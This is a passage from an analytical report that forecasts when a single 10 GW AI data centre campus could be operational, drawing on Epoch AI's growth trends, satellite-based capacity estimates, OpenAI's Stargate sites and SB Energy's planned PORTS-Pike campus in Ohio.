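|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Fast end of Epoch AI's interval | October 2028 | December 2028 |
| 10 months | Epoch AI's central estimate | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 12 months | Pilz and colleagues | September 2029 | January 2030 |
| 13 months | Slow end of Epoch AI's interval | December 2029 | May 2030 |
| 20 months | Epoch AI's fit to planned sites, discussed below | September 2031 | March 2032 |

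The doubling time affects the forecast date more than any other input. Nearly three doublings remain, so each extra month of doubling time delays the date by about three months. Raising the target by a quarter, to 10 GW of IT power, adds only about three months at the central rate. If New Carlisle's true capacity differs from the estimate by a factor of 1.4, the date moves by about five months.

The projection can also start from the fitted line instead of the latest record. Epoch AI's line passes 8 GW in January 2029, three months earlier than the projection from the record, because the line passed 1,037 MW in July 2026 and the actual record came in October. Starting from the line assumes that later sites will make up that delay.

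All of these dates are for a campus, which may or may not be a single training cluster.

### How much the trend can bear

The trend rests on only six data points, and they are not independent, since two of them are New Carlisle breaking its own record. Growth has also been uneven. The record rose from 398 to 910 MW in nine months, then by only 14% in the next seven. Adding the October record to the fit lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to almost 11 and delays 8 GW by more than two months, a larger shift than one new point should cause in a well-established trend.

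Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the record in May 2028 is 2.7 to 8.1 GW. The top of the interval reaches the 8 GW target that month. If the bottom keeps rising at roughly its final slope, it reaches the target around the start of 2030.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the sizes and dates of past records are estimates. Epoch AI expects an operational date to be within six months of the truth 80% of the time, which is a wide margin for a series less than two years long. In 10,000 simulations, it shifted the six points at random within such margins and refitted the line each time. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold growth a year, or doubling times of about 20 to 8 months. The slow end is somewhat exaggerated, because random errors in the dates tend to flatten the line.

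The choice of starting date also affects the result. Epoch AI starts in mid-2024 because the investment boom was then beginning to deliver finished data centres and its coverage is good from that point. Those reasons are sensible, but data from a boom alone cannot show how long booms last. The database's earlier entries are patchier. The largest site it lists for January 2021 had 48 MW. From then to October 2026, the capacity of the largest site doubled about every 16 months on average. At that pace, it would reach 8 GW in August 2030.

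Starting at a record causes a smaller error in the opposite direction. Papillion's 237 MW was two and a half times the largest earlier figure in the database, so comparing only the first and last records means starting from an unusually high point. That comparison gives a doubling time of a little over 12 months, longer than the fitted line's.

Enough time has passed to test the method by checking the supercomputer study's projections. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system would need 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW in June 2027. By mid-June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.3 GW of facility power, so the projection was too low by about a factor of two after only 15 months.

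This is partly because the study's sample included government machines, which grew more slowly than company ones, and the paper warned that company-only growth rates would give higher numbers. The 10-month trend doesn't have that problem but could easily have another. If it is also off by a factor of two, which is one doubling, the April 2029 date would move 10 months earlier or later.

### The expected pause

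Epoch AI expected in June that no site would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the record for computing capacity to return to its trend around the end of 2027, as two large sites opened.

The power record may not recover in the same way. In its September analysis, Epoch AI found that expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 would roughly keep up with the trend into early 2027, but that the three record-setting sites planned for 2028 have only about half the power needed to stay on it. More efficient chips could explain why computing is expected to recover when power is not. QTS Cedar Rapids, one of the sites behind the expected recovery in computing, has about three times Colossus 2's computing capacity in the June projections but only 20% more power in the September ones. Some of that difference may come from a revision made between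 the two dates.

Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the past and planned records together and found growth of 1.5-fold a year after the bend, which is the 20-month doubling time in the table. The bent line did better than a straight one on a standard statistical test that penalises added complexity. Epoch AI still regards this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because it rests on five projected points whose schedules could change.

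A temporary slowdown would delay 8 GW much less than a permanent one. If the largest planned site opens on schedule in May 2028 and the record then returns to doubling every 10 months, the record would reach 8 GW in November 2029, about seven months later than the central estimate. If the record instead kept doubling every 20 months after May 2028, it would reach 8 GW in May 2031.

### Do bigger projects take longer?

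Increasing lead times are also a theoretical reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* made this argument when the largest AI supercomputer known to Epoch AI needed about 300 MW.

The argument starts from investors' uncertainty about what AI will earn. Spending a thousand times more in one go would be ruinous if the returns disappointed, so investors prefer to grow in steps of perhaps tenfold. They build, release a product, see what it earns and then decide on the next step. But each step takes longer than the last, because a larger project needs things that take longer to make:

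| Computing investment by one company | What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

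Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. Investors wait longer for evidence before each increase, so growth slows even if nobody reaches a hard limit. The essay illustrates this with OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion of computing and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times delay this to about 2035.

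A 10 GW cluster, at roughly $300 billion, belongs in the last row of the table. Growing from 1.04 to 8 GW is most of a tenfold increase, so the final project would take about 11 months longer than today's. If companies started each project on the old schedule and only the building took longer, the cluster's date would move from April 2029 to roughly February 2030. If they also waited for one site to earn money before ordering the next, the delays would add up and push the date later still.

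Epoch AI applies the argument mainly to a company's total computing capacity, since a company can keep training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that capacity. Reallocating capacity can't produce a single 10 GW campus, because someone has to build the whole campus.

In the essay, Epoch AI conceded that companies can sometimes shorten lead times. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, though one to two years is more typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and put up several buildings at once. Investors might also find ways to predict revenue without waiting for a finished product. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but thought it might be half as large as its main estimate.

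The best reply comes from more recent evidence. The essay gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site, a lead time of four to five years, but Epoch AI now projects it for 2028. Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, and its *AI data centers* still describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. Growth in the supply of new chips has not slowed recently either. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, although it grew faster in 2023.

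Epoch AI's build times are good evidence that lead times did not lengthen much between 300 MW and 1 GW. However, Epoch AI counts from the start of construction, whereas the lead-time argument counts from the first plans. Two years of building could follow several years of arranging land and power.

It is much weaker evidence about 8 GW. On the 10-month trend, the record has to rise from 4 to 8 GW in the final ten months, or 400 MW a month. Colossus 2 averaged about 59 MW a month from cleared land to 946 MW, and New Carlisle averaged about the same in its fastest nine months. A developer would have to build about seven times as fast as either, or start much earlier and take longer. To reach 8 GW in April 2029, construction would have to start by April 2027 if it takes two years, or by April 2025 if it takes four.

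## Counting the sites under construction

A 10 GW campus is visible long before it opens, because contractors clear several square kilometres of land and put up buildings that satellites photograph every few days. Counting the sites already under construction is therefore a useful check on the growth trend, and it gives a less optimistic forecast. The largest tracked site should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, about half of what the trend implies for that date and little more than a quarter of the 8 GW that a 10 GW cluster needs.

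### How outsiders date and measure a data centre

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media, and other databases, but its researchers find some by searching an area themselves. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. In Mississippi, they knew only which county an Amazon campus was in, and identified it because its buildings matched Amazon's in Indiana.

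Analysts can distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators along the building, and a nearby substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

To study build times, Epoch AI looks for three dates at each campus: the start of land clearing or construction, the first sign of a live electrical load, and the earliest point at which facility power reaches 1 GW. It often infers the second date by assuming that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Recent buildings suggest that this is a low estimate. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the record for Amazon's Indiana campus, dates Building 11's finished roof to May 2025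 and its start of operation to 227 days later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a gap of at least 239 days for Building 4.

To estimate capacity from the cooling equipment, the researchers measure the fans and work out how much heat each unit can remove. The formula is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in the building's permit implied almost exactly the same figure. But the method fails badly if someone misidentifies the equipment. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much.

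A chip count gives a better estimate when available. SpaceX's filing for its stock offering listed three batches of chips at Colossus 2, with about 210, 220 and 400 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. These total 830 MW, and multiplying by the usual factor of 1.14 gives the 946 MW of IT power recorded for June 2026. Estimates based on the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines were about 850 MW and 900 MW, respectively.

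New Carlisle is harder to assess because Amazon cools it with outside air, so there are no fans to count. Its first seven buildings are well documented, since the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running there. The latest step, from 910 to 1,037 MW, is based on much weaker evidence. Epoch AI assumed that two more roofs were finished in January 2026, allowed the usual five months, and added four more because the cooling looked incomplete. This gave the date of 19 October, from which the extrapolation to April 2029 starts.

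The usual error range for IT power, a factor of 1.4 either way in 80% of cases, leaves out some kinds of mistake. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May, then a record. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gave only 536,000, so the May record probably belonged to New Carlisle. Counts of working buildings can also be wrong. One version of an April 2026 Epoch AI report put Abilene's capacity at 0.6 GW, with four buildings running, and another put it at 0.3 GW. Oracle, which owns the chips, posted on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, which fits two buildings.

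Company statements need checking just as much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. It recommends using images as one of several kinds of evidence. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had objected in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The report acknowledges that satellites cannot see the chips, but argues that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so its support for satellite tracking is not fully independent.

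### The largest sites now and as planned

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW of IT power. Its newer list puts Colossus 2 ahead with 1,246 MW, or about 1.7 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. Abilene is third with 824 MW and Prometheus fourth with 676 MW.

The new record barely changes the trend forecast. If capacity starts at 1,246 MW at the beginning of December 2026 and doubles every 10 months, it reaches 8 GW in late February 2029 instead of early April.

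The 99 sites in the database have a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, an average of about 160 MW per site, and 20.4 GW of facility power. A single cluster with 10 GW of facility power would be about half the size of all 99 combined.

The next table gives the largest planned sizes, with the newest projection for each site.

| Site | IT power now | Planned IT power | Projected date | Main basis for the date |
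|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | May 2028 | Average two-year build time |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 2,064 MW | Late 2029 | Images, filings and grid data |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | March 2028 | Pace of the earlier buildings |
| Stargate New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 MW | End of 2028 | Permit date plus a year |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | February 2027 | Building plans |

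Most of these dates are Epoch AI's estimates, not the companies' published schedules. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* counts two years from the levelling of the ground in May 2026. Its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* starts from the December 2027 end of construction listed in a stormwater permit, then adds a year to be cautious. The evidence is generally better for the sites' capacities than for the dates. For instance, New Carlisle's planned capacity comes from an air permit filed in May 2026.

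The 6 November ranking listed Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 1,632 MW in 2028. On 27 November, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* raised the planned size to 2,064 MW and moved completion to the last quarter of 2029. The earlier date had counted against the argument that bigger projects take longer. The new date falls within the lead-time essay's range, although the planned site is now larger and part of it could still open in 2028.

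### Why the plans fall short of the trend

If the record doubles every 10 months, Epoch AI's fitted line puts it at a little under 5 GW of IT power in May 2028. Applying the same growth rate to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in October 2026 gives 3.8 GW. Fairwater should have about 2.3 GW by May 2028, so the plans are seven to eleven months behind the trend. Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Fairwater would still have only 3.2 GW if it turned out 1.4 times as large as estimated.

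The more serious objection is that the list leaves out sites nobody has started building. Epoch AI adds a planned data centre only once construction has begun and completion looks likely, so in practice the list covers only the next two or three years. A developer could break ground in January 2027 and have a large site running by May 2028.

A list drawn up in December 2024 under the same rules would have missed Colossus 2, because its builders began clearing land in February 2025. The list would have included New Carlisle, which had 910 MW by March 2026. In June 2026, eighteen months after the list's date, Colossus 2 raised the power record by 4%, and it is now about 20% ahead.

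One example is not enough to show how much a future list will miss, but a new site would have to grow much faster than Colossus 2 to reach 5 GW by May 2028. Starting from bare ground, it would need to add almost 300 MW of IT power a month. Colossus 2 averaged about 61 MW a month to June 2026, and at that pace a new site would have about 1 GW by May 2028.

Expansions of sites already on the list are a more likely source of extra capacity. Fairwater's builders replaced the original layout for one part of the site with a nine-building design after work had started. Hyperion could grow even more. According to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the campus will expand to 5 GW of IT capacity, more than twice what Epoch AI counts. At a PUE of 1.2, that is 6 GW of facility power, which is still well short of the threshold.

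The database may also omit sites abroad. It covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so much may be missing. The evidence from China doesn't suggest a very large hidden site, though. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to a November 2026 report by Epoch AI.

The count is therefore strong evidence against a 10 GW cluster in 2028 and moderate evidence against one in 2029. To reach 10 GW in 2029, a site would have to start soon and grow much faster than any has so far. The count is almost no evidence about 2031, because we wouldn't expect to see most of the construction for a 2031 cluster yet.

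### From ground-breaking to the first gigawatt

Three of the sites that Epoch AI expected to lead in 2026 have passed 1 GW of facility power. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months from the start of land clearing, New Carlisle about 25 months, and Abilene an estimated 29. Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI began with an existing building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, a July 2026 record for another Texas site, gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years and calls the base rate "still unproven".

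That median leaves out slow projects, since a site enters the calculation only when it reaches a gigawatt. Microsoft started clearing land for its Fairwater site in Georgia in April 2023, and the site has not yet reached a gigawatt. Work on Fairwater Wisconsin began in July 2023. Its second building, due in February 2027, would bring it to about 0.9 GW of facility power, so its first gigawatt will probably take at least four years. Some of the delay is because Microsoft paused work on the second phase there in January 2025, and forecasters need to allow for such pauses.

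How a site builds its first gigawatt is also a poor guide to how it would reach 10 GW. New Carlisle added about 57 MW of IT power a month in its fastest nine months. At that pace, growing from today's 1,037 MW to 8 GW would take a little over ten years. A developer who wants 10 GW this decade has to construct many buildings at once, with enough electricity, equipment and workers for all of them.

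### How the November 2025 projections turned out

When Epoch AI launched the database on 4 November 2025, it named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. The table compares those months with its later estimates. The facility figures use a PUE of 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene, and 1.2 for the rest.

| Site | Projected month for 1 GW of facility power | IT power reached | Facility power | Result |
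|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW on 23 March | 1.1 GW | Two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW by 15 June | 1.3 GW | Two to four months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville | March 2026, "borderline" | 636 MW since 14 June | 0.8 GW | Missed |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW by early December | 0.8 GW | At least six months late |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW on 1 November | 1.2 GW | Three to four months late |

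The projections look less accurate if they are read as IT power. No site had 1 GW of IT power by its projected month, and only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have that much now.

Fairwater Atlanta is the site that most clearly falls short of 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no growth beyond its present 636 MW of IT power, which is under 0.9 GW of facility power even at a PUE of 1.4. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but it is not publicly known whether Microsoft will be the tenant. Meta's Prometheus, which combines tents, rented space and ordinary data centre buildings, may still reach 1 GW. In October, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1,022 MW of IT power in the third quarter of 2028.

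The first building at Fairwater Wisconsin opened on 16 April 2026; it had been forecast to open in March. The expected completion date has moved from September 2027 to May 2028, and the planned computing capacity has fallen from about 5 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Most of the outcomes are also Epoch AI's estimates, so this check of its work is largely not independent. The evidence for Abilene is firmer, because an Oracle executive said on the company's 10 September earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. At Epoch AI's best estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building, six buildings make 882 MW, so the site missed its July date.

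Thirteen months after the projection, the five sites it named are the five largest in the database, but the projected dates were consistently too early. Abilene's completion date slipped by about 40% of the time remaining when the forecast was made, and Fairwater Wisconsin's has slipped by about 36% so far. If Fairwater's remaining 17 months stretched by a similar share, it would finish around the end of 2028 instead of in May of that year. Epoch AI has since become more cautious about several sites, but its date for Fairwater assumes an average build time with no allowance for delay.

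### Stargate: 10 gigawatts in seven places

OpenAI's Stargate programme shows how a company can approach 10 GW in total without building a single cluster close to that size. By September 2025, OpenAI had announced 7 GW of sites towards a goal of 10 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* (2025). By April 2026, Epoch AI had found active development at seven US sites, with planned facility power of about 9.6 GW in total.

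| Site | Planned facility power | Construction began | Latest observed stage | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | All eight buildings probably running, November 2026 | Complete |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | August 2025 | Steel frames for three buildings, April 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | October 2025 | Structural work, no finished roofs, June 2026 | Late 2028 |
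| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | September 2025 | First building framed and partly roofed, March 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Foundations, February 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Foundations, March 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Some cleared land, February 2026 | Unknown |

These figures are easy to add up wrongly because the companies don't all report the same kind of power. Vantage, the developer at Shackelford, reports 1.4 GW of IT power for the site. Epoch AI converted this to 2 GW of facility power, because the Texas heat and closed-loop cooling increase the overhead. The site is therefore larger than Saline Township, though the companies' figures make the two look the same size.

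Only Abilene is running, so OpenAI has about an eighth of the programme's planned capacity. The other 8.4 GW would have to come online over the next two years, at an average of more than 300 MW a month. No single campus has come close to that pace so far, but the work is spread across six construction sites. Shackelford would need to average only about 50 MW of facility power a month from the start of land clearing to its planned completion, compared with about 40 MW at Abilene.

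The shared "late 2028" date is less precise than it looks. For Milam, the usual build time gave a date of January 2028, but Epoch AI chose the end of that year because delays are more common than early finishes. OpenAI was more optimistic, announcing that Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027.

Shackelford has the most detailed schedule, though it has already changed. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the first building to be running in January 2027. A month later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* took the construction dates from state filings and added six months for installing and testing equipment. It estimated that the first 140 MW of IT power would be running in August 2027 and the tenth building in November 2028.

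If all seven sites finish as planned, OpenAI will have almost 10 GW across them, but the largest will have only 2.2 GW. OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over a 900 MW project next door, which will still be built but will be part of Microsoft's fleet.

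## The Ohio campus: a schedule for 10 gigawatts

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease of about 8 GW of IT power at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, southern Ohio. It is the largest campus OpenAI has agreed to use, and is separate from those seven sites. The developer is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The campus is named after the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium there until 2001.

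PORTS-Pike has a tenant, a known number of buildings and a published end date, so it gives forecasters more specific evidence than the growth trend does. Under the companies' schedule, it reaches 10 GW at the end of 2032, more than three and a half years after the April 2029 date implied by extending the trend. A 10 GW cluster could be operational sooner only if another site gets there first or SB Energy finishes early.

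### Why the campus is both 10 GW and 8 GW

SB Energy (2026) and SoftBank plan to build power plants with at least 10 GW of capacity, which they expect to support 8 GW of IT power, the power used by computing hardware. Some announcements use both figures without explaining the difference. For instance, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a notice from the developer's law firm, describes a "10 GW data center" in which OpenAI is the customer for "8 IT-GW".

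Facility power has to be worked out from the buildings, since neither figure measures it. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, found the building details in SB Energy's filing to sell shares on the stock market. The filing lists 17 buildings totaling 8,024 MW of IT power, in one group of nine (4,248 MW) and another of eight (3,776 MW). Both groups average exactly 472 MW per building, which suggests a standard design. Each building would have about 1.7 times the IT power of Colossus 1.

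Whether the finished campus counts as 10 GW depends on its PUE:

| PUE | Facility power of all 17 buildings | Buildings needed for 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9.6 GW | More than 17 |
| 1.25 | 10.0 GW | 17 |
| 1.4 | 11.2 GW | 16 |

If SB Energy leaves out two buildings, the campus will fall short of 10 GW at any of these ratios. OpenAI says the site will use closed-loop, air-cooled equipment. Epoch AI assumed a ratio of about 1.4 for closed-loop cooling at the Shackelford site in Texas, but southern Ohio is cooler, so a ratio between 1.25 and 1.4 is a reasonable guess.

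Ten gigawatts of power plants for about 10 GW of demand leaves little or nothing in reserve. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Texas has about 1.5 times as much generation as IT power, compared with 1.25 times in Ohio. But the Ohio power plants will connect to the grid, so other plants can supply power if one stops.

### The schedule and the pace it requires

SB Energy and federal officials held a ground-breaking ceremony on 20 March 2026, but construction did not start immediately. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reported in August that SB Energy planned to start building in October. By mid-November, the company was only beginning to grade a limited area, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026).

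| Date | Planned step | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Construction starts | Missed |
| End of 2026 | Construction of the first 800 MW starts | SB Energy still expects this |
| Early 2027 | Construction of the first gas plant starts | Waiting for state approval |
| 2028 | First 800 MW starts to arrive, in phases | Date unchanged since March |
| Third quarter of 2028 | First gas plant starts running, in phases | Waiting for state approval |
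| 2028–2030 | First 4.25 GW of IT power arrives | Not under construction |
| 2032 | Build-out ends | Not under construction |

The dates for the gas plant come from Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). The 2028–2030 period for the first 4.25 GW comes from 정's *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (2026), a Korean news report on the share filing.

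The start of construction has slipped by about two months, but the date for first power hasn't changed, which leaves less time to build the first phase. Epoch AI estimates that a first gigawatt usually takes 2 to 2.5 years to build, so it would be finished between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029.

SB Energy's other large project, the Stargate site it is building in Milam County, Texas, suggests a similar or later date. The site has 753 MW of IT power, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). At Epoch AI's usual build time, Milam would have taken 28 months from the start of construction, and Epoch's more cautious estimate is 39 months. If the first 800 MW in Ohio took as long, counting from December 2026, it would be complete between April 2029 and March 2030. Some capacity could still arrive in 2028, and SB Energy promises no more than that in its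 latest wording.

If the first phase's 800 MW is IT power, the campus needs another 7,224 MW after that phase. Delivering it between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032 means adding about 1.8 GW a year, or roughly one building every three months. The next table compares this rate with the fastest growth at existing sites.

| Site and period | IT power added | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, June 2025 to March 2026 | 512 MW | 0.7 GW |
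| Colossus 2, January to early December 2026 | 1,007 MW | 1.1 GW |
| PORTS-Pike, 2029 to 2032 (planned) | 7,224 MW | 1.8 GW |

SB Energy would have to add capacity about 1.6 times as fast as Colossus 2 grew in 2026, and do so for four years. Colossus 2 briefly exceeded that required rate, adding 456 MW between early April and mid-June. A developer with a standard design and several crews might therefore be able to put up 1.8 GW of buildings a year, but supplying them with electricity looks harder.

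### What the later phases need

The first 800 MW can mostly use the existing network of AEP Ohio, the local utility. OpenAI says that later phases will need new power plants and transmission lines, and that development depends on "the necessary infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews, and financing being in place".

| Requirement | In hand | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and chip supplier | OpenAI's lease; Nvidia as exclusive supplier | – |
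| Land | Options on private parcels | Published locations for most of the buildings |
| Gas plants, 9.2 GW in total | Plans for a first plant of about 1.8 GW | State approval and construction of the first plant; the other 7.4 GW |
| Gas supply | A proposal for a 33-mile pipeline | Construction |
| Transmission | A preferred route for a 50-mile line | State approval and construction |
| Water permits | A stormwater permit and permission for limited grading | Federal and state permits to fill streams and wetlands |
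| Financing | Nvidia's guarantee for the first 4.25 GW of IT power | Money to build each phase |

The gas plants are probably the biggest obstacle. On 19 November, Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) reported that state regulators were still considering the first one. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which has to approve it, did approve gas plants for two other Ohio data centres that day, including one of 1,350 MW, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026).

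Approval would not settle who pays for the plants. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) reports that SB Energy told investors the plants are being developed by a SoftBank affiliate that SB Energy does not control. At the time of the filing, nobody had financed, contracted for or built the plants. SB Energy has therefore leased out buildings whose power supply depends on another company.

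The existing grid can supply about 800 MW and the first gas plant would add up to 1.77 GW, for a total of up to about 2.6 GW. At a PUE of 1.25, each building needs 590 MW of facility power, so by a rough calculation that would be enough for four buildings. The other thirteen would need more gas plants or a much larger supply from the regional grid. Latitude Media considers the larger grid supply unlikely because the grid is already short of capacity.

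The 765-kilovolt transmission line would run from a new substation in Pike County to one in Gallia County. Data Center Frontier compares it to the infrastructure that normally serves major power stations. AEP Ohio has chosen its preferred route after surveys and public meetings, but the line needs the Power Siting Board's approval.

Permits have already changed the plan. In April, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) said the campus would be on leased federal land at the old uranium plant. According to Salley, SB Energy has since told investors that most of the buildings will be on private land nearby. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, its request for help with federal permits, covered about 2,700 acres of private land.

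Building there means filling in streams and wetlands, which requires a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers and another from the state. Key parts of the federal review were due to finish in late December 2026. But in September, the federal Permitting Council said the Army Corps permit would be late because SB Energy had redrawn the project area to avoid a cultural site. Forster reports that the area in the application has shrunk from over 1,000 acres to under 500.

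The state was still taking public comments on its own permits on 4 November. Salley (2026) reports 14 affected streams and 18 affected wetlands in *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*. Contamination from the uranium plant also complicates the project. The state environmental agency warned that pumping groundwater near the campus could spread polluted water beyond the federal site (Salley, 2026, *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*).

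SB Energy says it still plans 10 GW across "multiple standalone projects", and that the current application covers only some of them. The smaller area therefore does not prove that the campus will be smaller. But the state filings Salley examined describe only six large buildings near one road and a separate computing project along another. Six standard buildings would have 2.8 GW of IT power, about a third of the total.

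SB Energy, which has no data centre in operation, also has to raise money for construction. Quartr's summary of its 19 November filing puts spending on data centres at $173 billion over about six years, excluding chips, which customers provide. That would build 8.8 GW of IT power, including 8.0 GW at PORTS-Pike. SB Energy reportedly hopes to raise $5–7 billion by selling shares, so almost all the money would have to come from elsewhere even if the sale goes well. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the sale may not happen until 2027.

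### The county's draft terms

Local officials are negotiating as if SB Energy may not build the whole campus. On 18 November, the Pike County commissioners approved a term sheet, a summary of proposed terms for a later contract. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the term sheet is not binding and that the county's lawyer told the meeting SB Energy would pay nothing until both sides signed a definitive agreement. Eleven days later, Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) described the benefits as still under negotiation.

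The document, published by Pike County (2026), allows for "up to seventeen data center buildings". In return for tax exemptions, SB Energy would make several kinds of payment, including these:

| Payment | Amount | When SB Energy would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Advance payments in place of property tax | $120 million in total | $10 million on signing, then each September from 2027 to 2029 |
| Upfront investment | $300 million in total | $100 million each when construction financing closes for buildings 1, 3 and 5 |
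| Annual payments in place of property tax | $5.4 million per building | Every year for 15 years, for operating buildings only |
| Guaranteed local sales tax payments | $5.9–8.8 million per building | Every year for 15 years, for operating buildings only; conditions still under discussion |

The county values the payments in place of property tax at $1.5 billion and the sales tax guarantee at $1.5–2.25 billion, but both totals assume all 17 buildings. Only $120 million of the payments in place of property tax is due even if no building operates. SB Energy would owe the whole $300 million by the time it finances building 5, provided a new port authority approves a tax exemption for construction materials. Five buildings would have 2.4 GW of IT power, less than a third of the campus total.

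The county would therefore get some money early even if construction stopped, but most of the total depends on how many buildings operate. Under the terms, SB Energy would arrange financing for individual buildings, so reaching 10 GW could take as many as 17 separate financing decisions. Only the advance payments have calendar dates, and those dates don't show when any building will open.

### On time, late or partly built

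In the on-time case, SB Energy finishes all 17 buildings by the end of 2032. The campus would then meet the model question's power requirement in late 2032 or early 2033, depending on how quickly OpenAI fills the last building with chips and completes 30 days of operation.

Delays at earlier sites suggest a later date. Completion at Abilene and Fairwater Wisconsin slipped by 36–40% of the time remaining when Epoch AI made its forecasts. PORTS-Pike was a little over six years from scheduled completion when OpenAI announced the lease. A similar slip would add 27 to 31 months and move completion to the spring or summer of 2035.

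An estimate based on construction speed gives almost the same completion date. If the first 800 MW is ready at the end of 2028 and the campus then grows by 1.1 GW a year, the rate at which Colossus 2 grew in 2026, it will be complete in mid-2035. If the first phase takes until March 2030, as the cautious Milam estimate would imply, the completion date moves to late 2036.

SB Energy could also stop partway. A natural stopping point is after the first nine buildings, because Nvidia has guaranteed only those and has an option on the rest. If the other gas plants are never built, the campus could stop at about four.

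| Case | Facility power at a PUE of 1.25 | When it reaches 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 GW | Late 2032 or early 2033 |
| Delayed | 10 GW | About mid-2035, possibly late 2036 |
| Nine buildings | 5.3 GW | Never |
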